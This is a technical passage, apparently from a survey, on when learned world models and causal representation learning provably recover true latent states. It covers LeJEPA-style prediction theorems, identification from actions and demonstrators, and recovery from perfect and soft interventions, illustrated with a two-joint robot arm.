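In simulations with ten latents, Lachapelle and colleagues found that a suitable penalty on arrows improved the match between individual true and learned latents. With most competing methods, linear regression on the learned latents predicted the true ones well, but individual latents matched poorly, so these methods had recovered a linear mixture of the true latents. The penalty usually helped somewhat even when the data violated one of the assumptions, except when there were no actions and too little variation in how the latents influenced one another.

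### Influence within a time step and the number of latents

All these theorems assume that latents do not influence one another within a time step. Lachapelle and colleagues defend this assumption for fast enough sampling, because no causal effect travels faster than light. But a camera that takes one frame per second captures many causes and their effects in the same frame.

Suppose a stiff spring makes the elbow follow the shoulder almost at once, so that z₂ = z₁/2 + e, where e is an independent disturbance. Suppose also that the spreads of z₁ and e vary enough between jobs to satisfy the variability condition. The variables that meet the theorem's assumptions are then z₁ and e. A model with these latents can include the spring's effect in its observation map and fit every picture perfectly, but it will recover e = z₂ − z₁/2 instead of the elbow angle. If engineers then proved that e stays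 below 120 degrees, the elbow could still reach 150 degrees with the shoulder at 60. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe a method that deliberately recovers the independent disturbances behind two observed variables to find out which variable causes the other.

The theorems also assume the number of latents is known. Without noise, it can in principle be inferred from the data. For example, pictures of an arm with two joint angles form a two-dimensional surface, and no continuous one-to-one function can map a three-dimensional range of latents onto it. But when there is noise of unknown strength, a latent that changes the picture only slightly is hard to distinguish from it. Engineers may therefore give the model more coordinates than the system needs and then have to decide which ones to keep. For their cartpole plots, Hızlı and colleagues selected the four learned coordinates that correlated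 best with the true states. They could do this only because the simulator supplied those states.

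## Identification by predicting the next latent state, with and without actions

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts the representation of the next image instead of the image itself. It takes two related views, such as video frames x and x′, and trains the encoder f so that f(x) predicts f(x′) well. It does not need the labels for time segments or regimes that many nonlinear ICA theorems require.

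An encoder can satisfy this objective perfectly by giving every picture the same output, but the representation is then useless. This failure is called collapse. Earlier JEPAs avoided it with training tricks, such as comparing the encoder's output with that of a slowly updated copy of itself. Nobody knew what distribution the resulting representations would follow, so it was hard to prove anything about them.

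In *LeJEPA* (2025), Balestriero and LeCun replaced these tricks with an explicit constraint that the representations follow a standard Gaussian distribution, whose dimensions are uncorrelated and each have mean zero and variance 1. Their regulariser, SIGReg, projects the representations onto random directions and penalises any projection that does not look like a one-dimensional standard Gaussian, so it penalises a constant output. They chose the Gaussian because it minimises the worst-case error on later tasks, not because it recovers latents.

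### A world in which prediction recovers the latents

Klindt and colleagues proved that this recipe does recover the latents in a certain kind of world. It has N latents that are independent of one another, have the same distribution in both views, and change by a function of their own last value plus independent noise. The main theorem adds that the latents are standard Gaussian and that

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

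where η is fresh standard Gaussian noise and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. For the arm, this means that each joint drifts at random while something pulls it back towards its rest position.

LeJEPA in its basic form has no separate predictor. It just pulls the representations of the two views together, so in terms of the recovery map h the problem is to

minimise E‖h(z′) − h(z)‖² subject to h(z) ~ N(0, I).

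The constraint fixes the variance of each learned coordinate at 1, so the loss equals 2N minus twice the sum of the coordinates' correlations across time. Minimizing the loss therefore means finding the N features that change most slowly.

Hermite polynomials show which features those are. They are a standard set of polynomials that are uncorrelated with one another under a Gaussian distribution, and any function of the latents with finite variance is a weighted sum of them. For a single latent with ρ = 0.9, the first three are:

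| Degree | Feature, scaled to variance 1 | Correlation across time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | z | 0.9 |
| 2 | (z² − 1)/√2 | 0.9² = 0.81 |
| 3 | (z³ − 3z)/√6 | 0.9³ = 0.729 |

The second row follows from squaring the transition equation. Given z, the expected value of z′² is ρ²z² + 1 − ρ², so the expected value of z′² − 1 is ρ²(z² − 1). In general, a feature of degree d has correlation ρᵈ, including products of different latents such as z₁z₂, which has degree 2.

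Suppose 80% of a learned coordinate's variance comes from linear terms and 20% from quadratic ones. Its correlation across time is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.882, while a purely linear coordinate reaches 0.9. Any nonlinear distortion lowers the correlation. The loss is therefore at least 2(1 − ρ)N, and it reaches this minimum only if every coordinate is linear. Since the coordinates must also be uncorrelated with variance 1, the linear map must be orthogonal, so h(z) = Qz for some rotation or reflection Q.

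SIGReg alone would accept the spiral map, because the map preserves the Gaussian distribution. But the map sends the poses (1, 0) and (1.1, 0), which are 0.1 apart, to points 0.34 apart. Successive frames then have less similar representations, which raises the prediction loss.

The rotation cannot be removed because this world looks the same in every direction, and for the same reason the learned variables follow the same transition law as the true ones. The theorem applies to any measurable h, smooth or not, but an encoder can reach the minimum only if the observation map is invertible. Klindt and colleagues checked their proofs in the proof-checking language Lean, taking some standard lemmas as axioms.

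### Only Gaussian latents give linear recovery

A second theorem shows that the Gaussian assumption is necessary for this result. If every minimiser of the loss with uncorrelated, unit-variance coordinates is a linear function of the latents, then the latents must be Gaussian.

The argument is short for a single latent with density p that changes continuously under constant noise. Its slowest feature φ satisfies

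φ″ + (log p)′ φ′ = −κφ

for some positive constant κ. If φ is linear, say φ(z) = az + b, then φ″ is zero and the equation becomes (log p)′ = −κ(z + b/a). The log density is then a downward parabola, which makes p Gaussian. For any other density the slowest feature is still always increasing or always decreasing, so we recover the latent on a warped scale.

The Gaussian is the only latent distribution that allows recovery here, even though it is the only one that prevents recovery in linear ICA. The two results are compatible because ICA is meant to separate the individual sources, while LeJEPA leaves them mixed by a rotation. The theorem does not rule out recovering non-Gaussian latents with a different objective.

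### Near-optimal encoders

Real training stops short of the optimum. Let δ be the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum, adjusted for the representation's actual variance, and let ε be the distance between the representation's covariance matrix and the identity. With D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)), Klindt and colleagues prove that some orthogonal Q satisfies

E‖h(z) − Qz‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)².

For two latents with ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.018 and ε = 0.05, D is 0.1 and the bound is about 0.12, or 6% of the latents' total variance of 2. With ρ = 0.99 and the same δ and ε, D is 0.91 and the bound is 1.83, which guarantees almost nothing. When successive frames are nearly identical, quadratic features change nearly as slowly as linear ones, so a very distorted representation can still have a small excess loss.

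Klindt and colleagues found that the training loss predicted recovery well in their simulations. The bound would be harder to use with real data, because computing δ requires the true ρ and the bound assumes Gaussian latents.

Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, found that SIGReg does not reach its Gaussian target in practice. They also argue that the two parts of the objective conflict, because pulling views together ties a representation's length to its direction, whereas the two are independent in a standard Gaussian. Under the theorem's assumptions there is no such conflict, because Qz satisfies both parts perfectly. The finding therefore suggests that natural images and the usual ways of pairing them do not meet those assumptions, though weak regularisation may also partly explain why SIGReg misses its target.

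### Planning with a rotated state

The planning theorem takes the effect of each action on the true state as given and rewrites it in the learned coordinates. It therefore covers only the encoder's part of the problem, and a planner still has to learn what the actions do. The theorem also requires costs to stay the same under every rotation, which, read literally, allows only costs that depend on the distance from the origin. Reaching a goal pose also works, because the encoder rotates the goal along with the state, but a limit on the elbow angle alone does not work.

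Klindt and colleagues tested goal-reaching on 30 pairs of start and goal poses of the Reacher arm. For each pair, they drew a straight line between the representations of the two poses and looked up the pose nearest to each point along it. With an encoder trained on Gaussian data, the paths were no less efficient than straight lines in the true joint angles, within statistical noise. An encoder trained on recordings of a working policy produced less efficient paths.

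### Synthetic latents and a filmed arm

Klindt and colleagues measured recovery by R², the share of variance in the true latents that a linear regression on the learned ones explains. It stayed above 0.999 in simulations with 2 to 2,048 Gaussian latents and a nonlinear observation map. This confirms the theorem, but it was an easy test of the method because the encoder's architecture matched the observation map and, at 2,048 dimensions, a linear regression on the raw observations already had an R² of 0.77.

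The images of the Reacher arm are a harder test. When the joint angles followed the assumed Gaussian process, R² rose from 0.67 at ρ = 0.3 to 0.95 at ρ = 0.9 and above. When the frames came from 10,000 episodes of a trained policy, R² never exceeded 0.5 at any interval between frames. The arm, the camera and the rendering were the same, so the difference must come from how the arm moved.

That figure measures how well the true angles predict the representation. The representation predicted the true angles better. With frames eight steps apart, it predicted the shoulder angle with an R² of 0.80 and the elbow angle with 0.78, so it kept much of the information about the angles in a distorted form. The policy data also violated several assumptions at once. The angles were not Gaussian, the shoulder changed more slowly than the elbow, and the joints had limits. The experiment cannot show how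 much each violation contributed.

Engineers usually don't know how many latents there are. A further experiment used eight true latents and varied the number of encoder outputs. With fewer than eight outputs, the encoder recovered that many dimensions of the latent space well and dropped the rest. With more than eight, recovery levelled off and the representation's variance no longer spread evenly over all the outputs, a change engineers can observe without knowing the latents. Adding a predictor made little difference, with R² between 0.987 and 0.989 with or without one, but Klindt and colleagues warn that a flexible predictor could in principle hide a distortion in the encoder.

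### Controlled models and the representation margin

A model for control has to predict what happens under each action. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, by Zhang and colleagues (not the Zhang of the POMDP error bound), extends the theory to

z′ = Az + Ba + ξ,

where a is the action, A and B are unknown matrices and ξ is Gaussian noise. The state is again standard Gaussian at every step, and the behaviour policy makes states and actions jointly Gaussian. The learner trains an encoder, under the same Gaussian constraint, together with a predictor F that takes the present representation and the action and outputs the next representation.

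Recovering the state depends on how much of the next state is predictable. The predictable part, Az + Ba, has a covariance matrix whose eigenvalues we can call the predictable variances. A value of 0.9 means that the present state and action determine 90% of the next state's variance in that direction. The representation margin is

smallest predictable variance − (largest predictable variance)².

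The first term of the margin is a lower bound on the predictability of any linear feature, and the second is an upper bound on that of any nonlinear feature. If the margin is positive, every linear feature is therefore more predictable than any nonlinear one. When every latent has the same ρ and there are no actions, the margin is ρ² − ρ⁴, which is positive for any ρ between 0 and 1.

The condition can fail when the latents are not equally predictable. Predictable variances of 0.9 and 0.85 give a margin of 0.85 − 0.9² = 0.04, which passes, but variances of 0.9 and 0.7 give 0.7 − 0.9² = −0.11, which fails. A quadratic function of the first latent can then be more predictable than the second latent, so an encoder might do well by representing the first latent twice and dropping the second. Making one latent more predictable can therefore remove the guarantee. With variances of 0.85 and 0.75,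 the margin is about 0.03, but raising the first variance to 0.9 lowers it to −0.06.

Recovery may still succeed when the margin is negative. The Gaussian constraint excludes an encoder that outputs a latent and its square, and it may exclude all encoders of this kind. When Zhang and colleagues raised the margin from −0.26 to 0.24 in simulations, the errors fell smoothly, with no jump where the margin crossed zero.

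The margin also helps explain the Reacher results. In the policy data, with frames two steps apart, the correlation across time was 0.999 for the shoulder angle and 0.996 for the elbow angle. If the angles were Gaussian, a quadratic feature of the shoulder would have a correlation of 0.998, higher than the elbow's, and the encoder recovered almost nothing about the elbow (R² of 0.01). With frames 32 steps apart, the correlations were 0.959 and 0.928. The quadratic feature would then have a correlation of 0.920, lower than the elbow's, and the encoder recovered the elbow with an R² of 0.81. This is only suggestive, since the angles were not Gaussian.

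### When the data do not show what actions do

Recovering the state is not enough to recover the effect of an action. Suppose that a controller always sets a = 0.3z, so that the action depends entirely on the state. Three different models then make the same prediction, 0.8z, for every step in the data. They disagree as soon as someone chooses another action:

| Model | z = 1, usual action 0.3 | z = 1, action 0 | z = 1, action −0.3 |
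|---|---|---|---|
| z′ = 0.5z + a | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| z′ = 0.8z | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| z′ = 0.2z + 2a | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.4 |

In the second model the motor does nothing, and in the third it is twice as strong as in the first. No amount of further data from this controller can distinguish these models, even if the encoder is perfect. This is a serious safety gap because an emergency stop departs from the controller's usual rule.

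Zhang and colleagues measure the problem with an action-excitation margin. For a given state, the actions in the data vary to some extent, and the margin is the variance of that variation in the direction where it is smallest. It is zero for the controller above. If both margins are positive, every encoder and predictor that minimise the loss satisfy

h(z) = Qz and F(y, a) = QAQᵀy + QBa,

with the same rotation or reflection Q in both. The second equation holds for all states and actions, including ones that are rare in the data. It can extend that far because Gaussian actions with a positive margin cover the whole action space, if thinly, and the theorem requires F to be continuous.

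When the margin is positive but small, two models can fit the training data almost equally well and still make very different predictions when someone changes the actions. Suppose the controller adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that a = 0.3z + noise and the margin is 0.01. The predictions of the first and third models in the table differ by a − 0.3z, which is the noise. If the first model is true, using the third adds only 0.01 to the mean squared error on the training data, where unpredictable noise already contributes about 0.35. But if someone varies the actions with a standard deviation of 1, the extra error is 1.

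Zhang and colleagues prove this in general. For any excess error δ on the training distribution, there is a predictor whose error under such varied actions is δ divided by the margin. The result shows how large this error can be when training error is low, but it doesn't predict the error of a particular trained network. The encoder has a similar weakness, since the bound on its error is proportional to its excess loss divided by the representation margin.

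Their experiments used two-dimensional states and actions, with four nonlinear observation maps and 100,000 transitions per run. The policies combined a feedback rule with varying amounts of noise, scaled so that the overall spread of the actions stayed the same. With no noise, the model recovered the state well and predicted accurately for the controller's own actions, but it predicted badly for other actions. More noise reduced the error on those other actions and helped a planner that chose among 210 action sequences by their predicted end points. The chosen sequences often ended far from the goal when there was little noise, but very close to it when there was plenty. All these simulated worlds were linear and Gaussian, as the theorem assumes.

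Even varied actions do not help if the training method does not require the model to use them. In *UWM-JEPA*, Radha and Goktas (2026) trained a JEPA whose predictor had a base term and an action term. When the targets came from the recorded future, the action term shrank to about 3% of the base term's size. They explain that the target representation already contains the action's effect, so the predictor could reduce the loss without using the action. The two terms became equally large when Radha and Goktas instead restarted a simulator from the same state with freshly chosen actions and trained on the outcomes. The resulting model predicted the sign of a hidden velocity five steps ahead with 77% accuracy given the right actions and 64% given wrong ones. Engineers cannot restart a physical arm from an exact earlier state, so this remedy needs a good simulator.

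### Other ways to learn from actions

Recovering the latents only up to a rotation is not enough to read off the elbow angle. Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, prove that each latent component can be recovered separately when actions change the dynamics in enough different ways. Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *CausalWAM*, aim to recover only the latents that a demonstrator responds to. Sandilya, Liston and Grosenick (2026), in *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations*, start from the features of a pretrained image-generating model. Schur (2026), in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, deals with data without recorded actions.

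| Work | Source of identifying information | Main requirements | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klindt and colleagues | Similarity of successive frames | Independent Gaussian latents with equal ρ | State, up to rotation or reflection |
| Zhang and colleagues | Prediction from state and action | Linear Gaussian dynamics, both margins positive | State and average effect of actions, up to the same rotation or reflection |
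| Liu and colleagues | Differences in dynamics between actions | At least 2d + 1 suitable actions for d latents | Each latent, componentwise |
| Cheng and colleagues | Few latents influence each action | Demonstrator's response varies enough between states | Action-relevant latents, as a block |
| Sandilya and colleagues | Time or control labels | Pretrained features determine the state, and the older nonlinear ICA conditions hold | Each latent, componentwise |
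| Schur | Differences between demonstrators | Observed state, shared dynamics, very diverse policies | Actions and their effects, up to renaming |

In the theorem of Liu and colleagues, the action serves as the side information in nonlinear ICA. An arm with two joint angles, for example, needs five suitable actions. The dynamics can be nonlinear, but the noise in each latent must be independent, and the actions must change the shapes of the next-state distributions in sufficiently different ways. If those distributions are Gaussian, actions that change only the means, or only the variances, do not meet this condition. An ordinary motor shifts a joint without changing the noise, so its actions do not meet the condition. The theorem therefore does not give componentwise recovery in the linear Gaussian world of Zhang and colleagues, where the latents are recovered only up to a rotation.

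The theorem also seems to assume, without stating it, that the true latents are independent of one another at each moment. A spring between the joints would violate this assumption. The theorem's objective rewards representations with high entropy, which spread out as evenly as possible over a unit cube. With the theorem's weighting, the objective reaches its lower bound only if the learned coordinates are uniform over the cube and therefore independent. If each learned coordinate depends on one true latent, the true latents must be independent too.

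In simulations built to fit the theory, the average correlation between true and learned latents rose from 0.857 with five distinct actions to 0.959 with fifty. It fell when Liu and colleagues let actions change only the means or only the variances. They also compared their method with existing JEPA-style models on four visual control tasks. On one task, a nonlinear decoder recovered the state almost completely from one of these models' representations (R² of 0.989), but the representation's average correlation with individual latents was only 0.485 because the model had mixed the variables.

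Cheng and colleagues treat the action as an effect of the current state instead of a cause of the next one. When a person stacks blocks by remote control, the movements depend on the blocks and the gripper but not on the tablecloth. A model that fits the demonstrations can still mix the tablecloth into the variables it uses to choose actions. Cheng and colleagues prove that if the learned action rule has no more dependencies on latents than the true one, the variables it uses are an invertible function of the action-relevant latents alone. The result holds even if the data have no temporal structure and the tablecloth is correlated with the blocks.

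The proof requires the demonstrator to respond to the latent variables differently in different states. Suppose the action always equals z₁ + z₂. In a model that uses z₁ + z₂ as a coordinate, the action depends on one variable instead of two, so choosing the sparser model would give the wrong variables. If the demonstrator never had to react to a person near the table, that person's position counts as irrelevant under the theorem, much as a hazard does under bisimulation when the labels leave it out.

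In a simulation with 20 latents, four of which drove the action, the coordinates the method selected predicted those four with an R² of 0.996. The same model without the sparsity penalty reached 0.988. Each latent had its own observed coordinates, so there was little mixing to undo. On a set of simulated kitchen tasks, the method nearly doubled a robot model's average success rate. That result is evidence that the approach is useful, but it hardly tests the theorem, because the system applied the penalty to pieces of the image and kept a second, unrestricted path from image to action.

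Sandilya and colleagues leave the pretrained diffusion model unchanged and train only a small network on top of its features. Their theorem extends the guarantees of time-contrastive learning and its generalisation to this setup, provided the features determine the state. In three simulated systems, the learned variables jointly explained at least 99.8% of the state's variance, but the average correlation with individual state variables was only 0.63 to 0.70. The experiments therefore did not show the componentwise recovery that the theorem guarantees under ideal conditions. The iVAE did about as well, so the main benefit of the method is that engineers can reuse an existing model.

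They also tested predictions for a simulated two-legged robot under commands held out from training. For a command to walk backwards, the model predicted the right direction and general course of the response but underestimated its size. They used known states to convert the learned variables into physical ones, which would not be possible for a system whose state cannot be measured.

Schur studies what we can learn from recordings that don't include the actions, such as videos from the internet. The example is a television whose channel changes from time to time. Suppose the next channel is 1 or 2 with equal probability. A viewer might be pressing one of two buttons at random, with each button always selecting its own channel. Or each button might select its own channel only three times in four, and the other channel otherwise. Both explanations give the same data, so we cannot identify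 the actions or their effects from a single viewer's recordings.

Different viewers can provide the missing information if they use the same television and influence it only through the buttons. Each viewer's recordings show a different mixture of the same action effects. Schur proves that, with a known number of actions and sufficiently diverse viewers, the least spread-out set of effects that explains all the mixtures is the true one, up to the names of the actions. If the effects vary continuously from state to state, the names stay consistent, and a few labelled examples are enough to determine them.

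The diversity requirement is strict. With two possible actions, in every state one viewer must always take the first action and another must always take the second. Suppose instead that one viewer presses a perfectly reliable "next channel" button 90% of the time and the other presses it 20% of the time. The least spread-out explanation is then that one action changes the channel with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.2, which is wrong. With three or more actions, no viewer has to take the same action every time in a given state, but the viewers' policies must still cover a large part of the possible mixtures of actions.

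Schur's theorem also assumes that the observation contains everything relevant about the state, so it complements the results on encoders. The viewers must not differ in anything else that affects the outcome. If experienced operators tend to get the better-maintained robots, the method will attribute the difference between the robots to the operators' actions.

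## Identification from interventions: causal representation learning

Most theorems that separate individual latents assume that the latents do not influence one another within a time step. A stiff spring between the joints breaks this assumption, and a model that relies on the assumption recovers the disturbance z₂ − z₁/2 instead of the elbow angle z₂. Causal representation learning drops the assumption and tries to recover latents that cause one another. Independence can then no longer be used to identify the right variables. The learner also has to find the causal graph, which has an arrow from each latent to every latent it directly influences.

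Schölkopf and others set out the problem in 2021. As Yao and colleagues summarise it, high-dimensional data such as images come from a few causally related variables, and the task is to recover those variables and their relations, up to certain ambiguities. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) proves that some ambiguity always remains. Even interventions cannot determine the latents' names or scales, so componentwise recovery is the best possible result without further assumptions.

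The graph would be hard to find even if the latents were visible. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) gives the example of a chain X → Y → W with linear effects and Gaussian noise. The graphs X ← Y → W and X ← Y ← W can generate exactly the same data, but intervening to raise X changes W only in the first graph.

### The elbow angle and its rivals

Let the shoulder angle be z₁ = e₁ and the elbow angle be z₂ = a·z₁ + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are independent noise. For any number c, a rival model can keep z₁ and replace z₂ with z̃₂ = z₂ + c·z₁. Then

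z̃₂ = (a + c)·z₁ + e₂,

which is another valid causal model with the same noise. The rival's observation map subtracts c·z₁ from z̃₂ and then applies g, so the pictures do not change. If c = −a, the arrow from z₁ disappears and the rival's latents are independent, which von Kügelgen and colleagues call the "spurious ICA solution".

Changing the system helps only if the two models would describe the change differently:

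| Change to the arm | True model | Rival model |
|---|---|---|
| None | z₂ = a·z₁ + e₂ | z̃₂ = (a + c)·z₁ + e₂ |
| New distribution for z₁ | z₂ = a·z₁ + e₂ | z̃₂ = (a + c)·z₁ + e₂ |
| New noise e₂′ at the elbow | z₂ = a·z₁ + e₂′ | z̃₂ = (a + c)·z₁ + e₂′ |
| New spring with strength a′ | z₂ = a′·z₁ + e₂ | z̃₂ = (a′ + c)·z₁ + e₂ |
| Spring removed, elbow set to random r | z₂ = r | z̃₂ = r + c·z₁ |

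An intervention that changes only the noise at the elbow also changes only the noise in the rival model, so it cannot rule out any value of c. In *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) show that if every intervention changes only the noise of a latent that has causes, any causal graph is compatible with the data.

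A new spring is slightly more informative. With c = −a, the rival has no arrow in normal running but has one with the new spring, since a′ − a is not zero. Soft interventions are not allowed to add causes, so this rival fails and we learn that the shoulder influences the elbow. Every value of c that keeps both coefficients non-zero still gives a valid rival.

The last row is a perfect intervention, which must make its target independent of its former causes. In the rival, z̃₂ still has covariance c·Var(z₁) with z₁, so c must be zero. This argument requires knowing not just that the elbow moved randomly but that the intervention was perfect and had a single target. Otherwise, it could count as a soft intervention in the rival.

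### Linear observation maps

Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, turned this idea into a theorem for any number of latents. They assume that the observations are an invertible linear function of the latents, and that each latent is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise. With data from the undisturbed system and from one perfect intervention on each latent, they can recover the graph, the weights and the latents, up to order and scale. They do not need to know which latent each intervention targets.

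The proof is easiest to follow with Gaussian noise. If v₁ and v₂ are the noise variances, then

−2 log p(z) = z₁²/v₁ + (z₂ − a·z₁)²/v₂ + constant.

Each latent contributes one square. An intervention on the shoulder changes only the first square, so the difference between the two datasets is a multiple of z₁². A perfect intervention on the elbow replaces (z₂ − a·z₁)² with a multiple of z₂², so the difference contains two distinct squares. In matrix terms, the inverse covariance matrix changes by a matrix of rank 1 if the target has no causes and of rank 2 if it has some. A linear camera preserves these ranks, so we can compute them from the observations:

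1. Find an intervention with a rank-1 difference. Its target has no causes, and the difference gives that latent as a linear function of the observations, up to scale.
2. Project out the latents found so far. If an intervention's difference now has rank 1, all the causes of its target are among those latents. Repeat until every latent has a place in the causal order.
3. At this point each latent is known only up to added multiples of its ancestors, which are its direct and indirect causes. Use the perfect interventions to remove those multiples, as in the argument that c = 0.

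With soft interventions, only the first two steps work, and only if the interventions change more than just the noise. Those steps identify the ancestor relations, but not the direct arrows or the latents themselves.

One intervention per latent is also necessary in the worst case. In a two-variable example, Squires and colleagues intervene only on the cause, and a model with independent latents matches the true model's covariances both with and without the intervention. If all variables were visible, one fewer intervention would be enough in the worst case, so learning the observation map requires one extra experiment. With two latents, intervening only on the effect instead reveals the direction of the arrow, though preliminary calculations by Squires and colleagues suggest that the weights remain ambiguous.

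They also tried the method on gene activity in 90,000 lung cancer cells with various mutations of one gene, treating each mutation as an intervention. To have a known answer to check against, they fitted a model with ten mutations, simulated data from it and used the method to recover the model from those data. Because the fitted effects were small, they simulated between one million and 100 million cells. The experiment shows that the algorithm works given far more data than the biologists had, but it cannot establish whether a mutation alters only one mechanism in a real cell.

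*Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) proves that if the noise is not Gaussian, one perfect intervention per latent is enough to identify the graph and the weights, even when there are more latents than measurements. In that case the observation map is not invertible, so engineers could not recover the latents from a single observation.

### Nonlinear cameras

Buchholz and colleagues keep the linear Gaussian latents but allow any smooth invertible observation map. Inverse covariance matrices of the pixels are no longer useful, because a nonlinear camera scrambles them. The proof compares log densities instead. As in nonlinear ICA with side information, the camera's stretching is the same in every dataset and cancels when we subtract, which leaves

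log p(x | intervention) − log p(x | normal running) = a difference of squares of the latents + constant,

with a linear term if the intervention also shifts the mean. The difference again has rank 1 or 2. The sets of pictures on which it is constant therefore have a special shape in latent space, and this shape limits how a rival's latents can bend relative to the true ones. Working through the latents in causal order, Buchholz and colleagues show that no bending is possible, so the rival differs from the truth only by a linear map. The argument of Squires and colleagues then completes the proof.

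The theorem requires at least one intervention on every latent, and we must know which dataset was collected without interventions. Holding a joint still does not count as an intervention here, although it can when the map from latents to observations is linear. Pictures of an elbow clamped at 90 degrees cover only a thin slice of the possible poses, so there is no density ratio to compute for the other poses. Engineers would instead have to disconnect the spring and move the elbow randomly.

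Buchholz and colleagues trained a network to tell normal data from interventional data, using a last layer that has the same form as the formula above. On images of 2, 5 and 10 balls whose coordinates influenced one another, the average correlation between true and learned latents was 0.87, 0.94 and 0.89. An ordinary variational autoencoder scored between 0.19 and 0.31. The graph was harder to recover than the latents, with about 11 edge errors for ten balls in graphs that averaged 40 edges.

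These interventions shifted the means of their targets as well as removing the causes. Without shifts, the theorem still applies, but training often fails. On one synthetic dataset with a linear observation map and no shifts, the nonlinear version of the method had a correlation of only 0.05. Buchholz and colleagues attribute this to an optimisation failure, because the objective has many poor local optima.

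### Arbitrary causes and arbitrary cameras

A real spring may not be linear. Von Kügelgen and colleagues assume no particular form for the causal mechanisms or the observation map, only smoothness and invertibility. Their main theorem requires two different perfect interventions on each latent. We must know which two datasets share a target, but not which latent the target is.

Suppose someone disconnects the spring and moves the elbow at random, with mean 0 and variance 1 in dataset A and with mean 1 and variance 1 in dataset B. If both distributions are Gaussian,

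log p(x | B) − log p(x | A) = z₂ − 1/2.

The shoulder's distribution, the camera's stretching and anything the elbow influences are the same in both datasets, so they cancel in the ratio. The pictures alone now determine the elbow angle. For other distributions, the ratio depends only on z₂, and in a rival model it must depend on only one latent. If the ratio is always increasing or always decreasing, z₂ and that latent determine each other. Repeating the comparison for every pair gives componentwise recovery. The graph can then be recovered if the distribution is faithful to it, meaning that influences along different paths never cancel exactly.

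With only one perfect intervention on the elbow, we have to compare it with normal running. The ratio is then q₂(z₂)/p₂(z₂ | z₁), which depends on both joints. Here q₂ is the elbow's distribution under the intervention. For two latents, von Kügelgen and colleagues can still prove recovery with a longer argument. An intervention on the shoulder changes a factor that contains only z₁, so comparing it with normal running recovers z₁. Under the perfect intervention on the elbow, the distribution of z₂ doesn't depend on z₁, and the same must be true of the rival's second latent. For each value of z₁, a smooth invertible map therefore turns the same distribution of z₂ into the same distribution of the rival's latent. Such a map has to match percentile ranks, in the same or the reverse order, so it cannot vary with z₁.

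This argument holds only if the rival assigns the interventions to the right latents. To exclude rivals that swap them, the theorem has a "genericity" condition, which requires the ratio above to have a different distribution in normal running than under the intervention on the shoulder. Von Kügelgen and colleagues argue that only a deliberately tuned system would violate this condition.

They tested the two-latent theorem on 50 simulated systems by fitting models with every combination of graph and intervention targets. In most cases the correct combination fitted held-out data best, and only models with that combination recovered the latents. In another experiment with three latents, one intervention on each was usually enough for approximate recovery, so requiring pairs of interventions may be stricter than necessary. Other conditions are harder to meet. For instance, the densities must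 be positive over the whole real line, but a real joint has a limited range of motion.

Varıcı, Acartürk and colleagues (2024), in *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning*, remove the need to know which datasets intervene on the same latent. They assume two batches of datasets, where each batch has one perfect intervention on every latent. They also need data collected without interventions, which lets them drop the faithfulness assumption. Their algorithm uses the score, the gradient of the log density. If two datasets have the same target, the difference between their scores involves only that latent, while mismatched datasets generally produce differences that involve more.

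This is a bigger improvement than it may seem because, as Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, when each intervention has a single target, knowing which datasets share a target is the same as knowing all the targets, up to the names of the latents. But identification still takes many experiments. An arm and its surroundings with ten latents would need 20 perfect interventions plus a recording of normal running.

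Even after a successful recovery, the scale of each latent is arbitrary, so the model cannot predict the outcome of an intervention in units such as degrees. However, von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that the strength of each causal arrow is the same in every equivalent model. They measure strength by comparing the true distribution with one in which the effect receives an independent copy of its cause.

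### Soft interventions and changing environments

Perfect interventions are rare outside the laboratory. A worn spring, a heavier load or a warmer motor changes how a joint responds without cutting it off from its causes, and several such changes may happen at once. In *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2023) asked how fully the latent variables can be identified in this situation and which ambiguities are unavoidable.

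Their answer, as Ng and colleagues report it, is that we can recover the whole graph, but each learned latent may still be mixed with its surrounding parents. A surrounding parent of a latent is a direct cause of both the latent and everything the latent directly influences.

To see why these parents matter, add a wrist to the arm, with z₃ = b·z₂ + e₃, so that the graph is shoulder → elbow → wrist. If a rival replaces z₂ with z̃₂ = z₂ + c·z₁, the wrist's equation becomes

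z₃ = b·z̃₂ − b·c·z₁ + e₃.

The shoulder now influences the wrist directly, which adds an arrow, so a learner looking for the sparsest graph rejects the rival and recovers the elbow angle. The wrist, however, influences no other variable, so a rival can replace z₃ with z₃ + c·z₂ without adding an arrow. In this graph, the elbow has no surrounding parents, and the wrist's only surrounding parent is the elbow. If a cable also linked the shoulder directly to the wrist, the shoulder would become a surrounding parent of the elbow, and the original ambiguity would return.

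A latent that influences nothing else is therefore recovered only as a mixture with all of its direct causes. In the two-joint arm, that latent is the angle of the elbow, the joint whose limit the engineers want to prove. Soft interventions would give them the correct graph but no coordinate for the elbow angle alone.

Jin and Syrgkanis proved this level of recovery for linear latents observed through a linear map, with general environments. They also proved it for arbitrary latents and maps when each intervention has a single target and we know which datasets share a target. Ng and colleagues extended it to arbitrary invertible maps and soft interventions with several unknown targets, assuming each latent is a nonlinear function of its causes plus Gaussian noise.

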